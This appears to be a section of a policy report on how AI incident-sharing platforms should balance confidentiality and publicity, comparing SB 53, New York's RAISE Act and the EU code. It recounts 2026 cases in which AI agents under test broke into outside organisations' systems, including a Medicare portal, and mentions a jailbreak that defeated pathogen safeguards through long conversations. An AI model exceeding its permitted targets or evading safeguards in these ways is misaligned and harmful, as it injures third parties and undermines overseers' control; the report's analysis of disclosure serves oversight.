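Since October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, an independent public body similar to aviation's accident investigators, has also had legal powers to investigate safety problems across the health service. The law generally protects what people tell its investigators, though a court can order disclosure. There is little evidence yet on whether these changes have made patients safer.

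### Why legal protection was not enough

Comparing AIS with the PSOs suggests that legal protection matters less than companies and their lawyers often assume. AIS lost two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the 2015 Act was in force. The PSOs kept over half of general hospitals despite unfavourable court rulings. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because hospitals may have joined for other reasons and membership doesn't guarantee candour.

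The Justice Department told IC OIG that some companies still feared regulatory consequences or antitrust trouble, although the 2015 Act was supposed to address both. Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally could not recall a case in which they had used information shared under the Act as evidence. A public statement of how officials had used the information might have reassured companies more than further explanation of the statute.

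In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups that support Gold Eagle wrote that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. They may be right that companies won't start sharing without protection, but the experience of AIS suggests that companies also need useful information in return.

In the earlier example of six firms, each firm spends 2 to share a flaw and gains 1 from each of the other five reports. If only one report in five contains enough detail to act on, a firm gains 1 in total and loses money by taking part. If d, the weight on next quarter's gains, is 0.9 and withholding is always detected, at least 44% of reports must be usable for sharing to last. A host that sends out vague warnings therefore gives its members a reason to leave.

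Feedback showing which reports led to a repair can keep contributors involved. It also lets the platform count repairs, which are a better measure than submissions. If a tester sends in the pathogen jailbreak as 40 differently worded prompts, the count of reports rises by 40, but the count of repaired models rises by at most one for each vulnerable company. A platform that publishes only the count of reports rewards its members for sending in duplicates.

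An AI platform should also measure how much it depends on its largest contributor. One way is to square each contributor's share of the reports, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. The result is 6 if six firms contribute equally, and about 3.3 if one firm sends half the reports and the other five send a tenth each. For the federal collection in AIS in 2024, it was below 1.5, so the collection depended on little more than one source. The platform could publish this number every year without naming anyone. If it fell sharply, members would know that the platform had become more dependent on a few contributors before the largest one left.

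## What is kept confidential and what is made public

A sharing platform can publish how much it depends on its largest contributor without naming anyone, but most of what members submit is harder to publish. Companies want confidentiality before they will describe their failures, so outsiders have to take the platform's results on trust.

### Arguments for confidentiality

People tend to hide their mistakes unless someone protects them from the consequences. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum writes that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Aviation offers some support for this, as Danish air traffic controllers filed far more reports once parliament promised not to punish them, though the same law made reporting compulsory.

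But protecting the controllers from punishment and the press didn't require hiding what they reported. NASA publishes many of its reports from pilots, with identifying details removed, in a database anyone can search. The need for candour is therefore a better reason to hide who sent a report than to hide what it contains. With only six developers, though, a detailed description can reveal the sender, so a platform may have to withhold some of the content too.

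Some details would help attackers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps AI incident reports out of the state's public records partly because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. How long that danger lasts depends on how quickly people fix the flaw. Suppose 200 hospitals use records software with a flaw. The software's maker releases a patch, and the number of unpatched hospitals halves every week. Publishing how to exploit the flaw on the day of the patch would expose all 200 hospitals. After four weeks it would expose about 12, and after eight weeks about one.

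The danger to the hospitals justifies delaying publication by a couple of months. Permanent secrecy makes sense only for information that stays dangerous after every repair, such as a model's accurate answers about a pathogen. Attackers can do little with a platform's rules or its yearly number of reports, so the risk of attack is a poor reason to keep those secret.

Trade secrets also have value. Developers spend a great deal on training methods and private test sets, which rivals could copy for free if an incident report described them. But a company may call a fact a trade secret because it is embarrassing. If customers leave a developer after learning that its agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the developer loses money because of its own failure, not because a rival copied anything.

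SB 53 lets developers remove information from the safety documents they must publish when this is needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence if the stated reason was false.

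### Arguments for publicity

Outsiders need to be able to check what companies claim. In August 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several frontier developers, published an account of how models had broken into other organisations' systems during its tests. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the account used terms such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

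That month Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar problems in its own tests. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. An attacker would gain little from these details, so Irregular could probably have published the same kind of information.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that outsiders don't have to see everything if an independent evaluator does. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it was discussing a review by METR with access to all the transcripts. Independent review is a good answer for facts that must stay secret, as long as the evaluator publishes its conclusions and doesn't depend on the company for its income. In Delo, Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors.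 An agency would be more independent, because developers would fund the association.

People affected by an incident also have a right to know about it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or warn its customers. But this is a reason to tell the victim, who may not want the public to know. A small company might reasonably fear that other attackers would then try the same thing.

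Telling only the people at risk doesn't work when almost anyone could be harmed. The pathogen jailbreak threatens even people who have never used an AI model, and no company can notify them all privately. Health officials can receive the warning on their behalf, but the public can judge how those officials acted only if it eventually learns about the warning and their response.

Finally, closed groups favour their members. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum has no right to the forum's warnings, so the developer's users may stay exposed to a flaw that members fixed months ago. A platform can reduce this unfairness without publishing anything, by sending non-members a short warning when their models are vulnerable. Warnings would not help if all the members shared a failing that none of them wanted customers to hear about, and somebody outside the group would have to discover it.

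### Which facts, to whom, and after how long

These arguments concern different facts and recipients. A platform can therefore decide who should receive each fact about an incident and when, rather than making one crude choice between keeping the whole incident secret and making it public.

Suppose a developer discovers that an agent it was testing has copied patient records from a hospital. The agent exploited a flaw in the hospital's records software, and an outside firm had failed to seal off the test. A reasonable plan, counting from the day of discovery, might be:

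| Fact | Who needs it first | Who receives it next | When the public receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit details | The hospital and the software's maker, within 24 hours | Engineers at the platform's host, within a week, if they need to test a repair | 60 days after a patch is available, without working attack code |
| Affected systems | The hospital, the software's maker and the health authority, within 24 hours | Other hospitals with the same software, within three days, with advice on protecting it | When a patch is available |
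| Severity | The hospital and the authority, within 24 hours, as a first estimate | Patients, as soon as the hospital knows whose records the agent copied | Within 15 days, with corrections later |
| Cause | The firm that ran the test, at once | That firm's other customers, within two days | Within 60 days |
| Remedy | The hospital, as soon as one exists | Other developers, once it has worked | Within 60 days |
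| Company name | The hospital and the authority, within 24 hours | Platform members do not need it | Within 30 days, unless it would point attackers to an unfixed flaw |

The exact delays are debatable, but the order of disclosure matters. The test firm's other customers hear about the cause within two days because they could be running the same faulty test that week. They don't need to know which developer found the fault or which hospital was affected. Other hospitals need to know which software to protect, but not the method of attack.

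Naming the company is the most contentious choice. The plan names it because its agent harmed outsiders. If the agent had failed to get in, the platform could keep the company's name secret permanently, since near misses are the events a company can most easily leave unreported. But this would give companies a reason to class harmful events as near misses, so an authority or auditor would need to check some of those decisions against the developer's logs.

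Fixed deadlines are safer than a promise to publish once an investigation is complete, because the developer decides when that is. A developer that needs more time could ask the authority for an extension, which would at least leave a record of the request.

The pathogen jailbreak needs a different disclosure plan because there is no hospital to notify. After the repairs, the public could learn that long conversations had defeated several models' safeguards, but the models' answers would stay confidential.

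### Laws with private reports and public summaries

Some legislators have already divided information this way, with companies reporting to an authority in confidence and the public receiving a summary. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and credited California's law as its basis. Legislators planned to rewrite much of the RAISE Act the following year to match California's wording. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets precise deadlines for the developers that signed it.

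| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Largely modelled on California's | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
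| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; between 2 and 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
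| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Probably close to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| What the public receives | Anonymised yearly totals, developers' safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments | A yearly report from the new office, and developers' safety frameworks | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where they are needed to manage risk, but no regular summary of incidents |

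The EU code has the most detailed timetable. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can be short, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that require a finished analysis. California similarly lets a company amend its report when it learns more.

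California defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The duty to report incidents within 15 days applies to every developer of a frontier model, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for ignoring it, up to $1 million per violation.

The law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only staff who specifically need the summaries may see them. The office can therefore learn about risks from several companies' unreleased models, but the law does not require it to tell one company what it learned from another. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government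 and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

The public won't learn much about individual incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not be able to access companies' reports once the state office has them. The yearly summary goes to the legislature and the governor, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Anonymity will be difficult if the office has received only two or three reports. Even a short description of an incident could let readers match it to a company that was in the news.

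California's example matters because there is little comparable federal law. SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but Lee and Hedlin note that bills on reporting AI incidents have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

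### Four companies' breaches in 2026

Several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. Four cases show how long the news took to reach victims, governments and the public:

| Company | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victims | When it told a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
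| Meta (one company) | Unclear | Unclear, but probably by late July | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google (three companies) | May | Unclear, but probably by late July | It has told them, but the date is unclear | It says it notified authorities, but the date is unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI (Australia's Medicare portal) | 18 June, or 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | The same email, because the victim was a government agency | About 24 September |

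The first three cases involved tests run by Irregular, which had mistakenly left models with internet access. In the fourth, OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for Medicare statistics.

Anthropic's dates come from its own account, in which it doesn't mention telling any government. It published the incidents six days after finding them, the shortest gap of the four. In September, however, it disclosed a fourth break-in.

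Meta said much less, and its statement did not name the victim. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the statement to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. In the NPR interview *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called the statement "brief and vague". In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations covering tests of frontier models.

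Google kept quiet for longest. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, it confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, at least 110 days after they happened. A Google executive said the company had ensured that the three victims knew, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

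ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's reason for not announcing the incident was that its safety checks had worked as intended. The model had stopped by itself before doing further damage, but it had already entered three companies' systems. Google could have told the public about the faulty test without naming the victims or describing their weaknesses.

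The public had some clues. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer by August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular said early that month there were no "current open issues". That may have been true of the technical fault, but readers could easily have concluded that they had heard about every case.

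The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages in November. It took 98 days for the news to reach the public:

- For 55 days, until 12 August at the latest, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. It found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs.
- For another 29 days it knew and did not tell Australia.
- For about 14 days the Australian government knew and the public did not.

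More than half of the delay therefore came before OpenAI had anything to disclose, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

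The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A platform with a staffed contact point could have saved most of that time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies mainly on press reports, says Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

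OpenAI has since become quicker to disclose incidents. When its monitoring detected another agent breaking into a system in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Would the new laws have helped?

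The four cases probably did not meet California's definition of an incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 also did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's first yearly summary could therefore be accurate yet omit the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

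OpenAI now wants a broader law under which developers would monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would address the 55 days in which OpenAI had not recorded the Medicare breach. The amendment would also need to require developers to report such break-ins, since OpenAI could otherwise detect one without disclosing it.

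A broader definition would have led to an earlier report. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August.

But those reports would have gone to offices in California and New York. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, and foreign governments aren't on the list of bodies to which California may pass a report. Australia could still have learned nothing until September. A reporting law should require notice to victims as well as to the authority, and the first notice can be short. Australia is considering its own compulsory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

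### What earlier sharing could have prevented

Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault in Irregular's tests until July, so they had nothing to share when Google's first incidents occurred in May. Anthropic's own first incidents date from April. If either company had spotted the fault then and warned Irregular's other customers, Google could have stopped its tests, which might have prevented its break-ins.

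It isn't clear when Google first noticed its own incidents. If it noticed in May, a warning then would have given the other developers about two months to check their tests. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google may also have learned of the problem only then.

On 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI (2026). This sequence is evidence that public disclosure can warn other developers as well as embarrass the one that publishes.

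A faster private warning might also have helped Britain's AI Security Institute. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its incidents, the institute began a test in which models went beyond their permitted targets. Anthropic later concluded that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have kept its model off the internet, and the institute named unclear instructions about internet use as a possible cause of its own incident. A two-line warning to every testing organisation on 24 July could have prompted the institute to rewrite its instructions. However, that would have been just one day before the test, when Anthropic was only beginning to understand what had happened.

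Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers dangerous autonomy in AI models. It is not publicly known whether anyone used the Forum's private channel to warn about these incidents. The private warnings on record came from Irregular, which by 4 August had also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers.

A test firm can see when the same fault affects several customers, so it is well placed to warn them. But it also has reasons to keep quiet, since the fault may be its own and the customers pay it. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting. Developers could solve part of this problem with contracts that require a test firm to warn all its customers within two days of finding a shared fault, without naming the customer it affected first.

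In the Medicare case, the agency could have started repairing its portal up to 29 days earlier if it had been warned promptly, though a warning could not have undone the breach. The delay would have mattered if a criminal had found the same weakness in August. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

### What a platform can publish about itself

A platform can let outsiders check much of its work without exposing any member's confidential information. Its rules and member list are the easiest things to publish. The rules should cover who may join, what members may do with a report, how long the host keeps it, and what happens to a member that breaks the agreement. A smaller developer could then decide whether to apply, and customers could ask a company why it hadn't joined.

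Publishing the number and types of reports takes more care. If a platform with six members announces one biology-related flaw in the same quarter that a member withdrew a biology feature, readers will link the flaw to that member. Yearly totals are safer, and the host can merge any category with fewer than three reports into a broader one.

The host also has to say what it is counting. Anthropic described three incidents involving six test runs. Irregular argued that cases with the same underlying cause were "not materially separate incidents". A platform could therefore record Anthropic's cases as one fault, three break-ins or six failed tests. Any of these might be reasonable, but changing the method between years could make incidents appear to fall when they had not.

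Time to repair shows whether members act on the warnings, but an average or a median alone can mislead. If members fix nine flaws in five days each and take 200 days to fix the tenth, the median is five days and the average is 24.5. Publishing the median along with the age of the oldest unrepaired flaw would show both the usual repair time and any neglected flaw, without identifying the member responsible.

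To check what the totals can't show, an outside auditor could compare a sample of members' internal test logs with what they sent to the platform, confirm that they made the repairs they claimed, and look for improper uses of rivals' reports. The public would receive the auditor's conclusions and the sample size, but not the reports. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires outside safety auditors for AI, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The law could make auditors easier to find, though auditing a developer's safety practices differs from auditing a sharing platform.

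The American platforms that handle frontier AI publish little of this. The older federal programme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), does better:

| Platform | Rules | Members | Number of reports | Time to repair | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Summaries, but not the contract | Named | Not published | Not published | None publicly known |
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Brief descriptions | Named | Total evaluations up to May 2026, but not findings | Not published, apart from one example from OpenAI | None publicly known |
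| Gold Eagle | The presidential order and some operating details | Officials would not name the companies | Not published | Not published | None publicly known |
| AIS | Published | Yearly totals | Yearly totals | Not published | Yes, by inspectors general |

AIS shows that a platform can survive an embarrassing audit. The inspector general disclosed its losses and its dependence on one contributor, without naming that contributor. Companies could then judge whether joining was worth the effort. Gold Eagle could be audited the same way, because the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security both have inspectors general.

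Public incident registers are a partial substitute. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), names the company and summarises what happened, although an AI system wrote the text. The register draws on news reports, so it could not have listed Google's break-ins before the press found them in September.

The Frontier Model Forum has no inspector general, so its members would have to agree to an audit. Four of the six have agreed to hire external auditors under the White House Accord. Each of the four could ask its auditor to check what the company sent to the Forum and how it used what it received, and the Forum could publish the combined results. The extra cost would probably be small, since the auditors will be examining the companies' safety work anyway.
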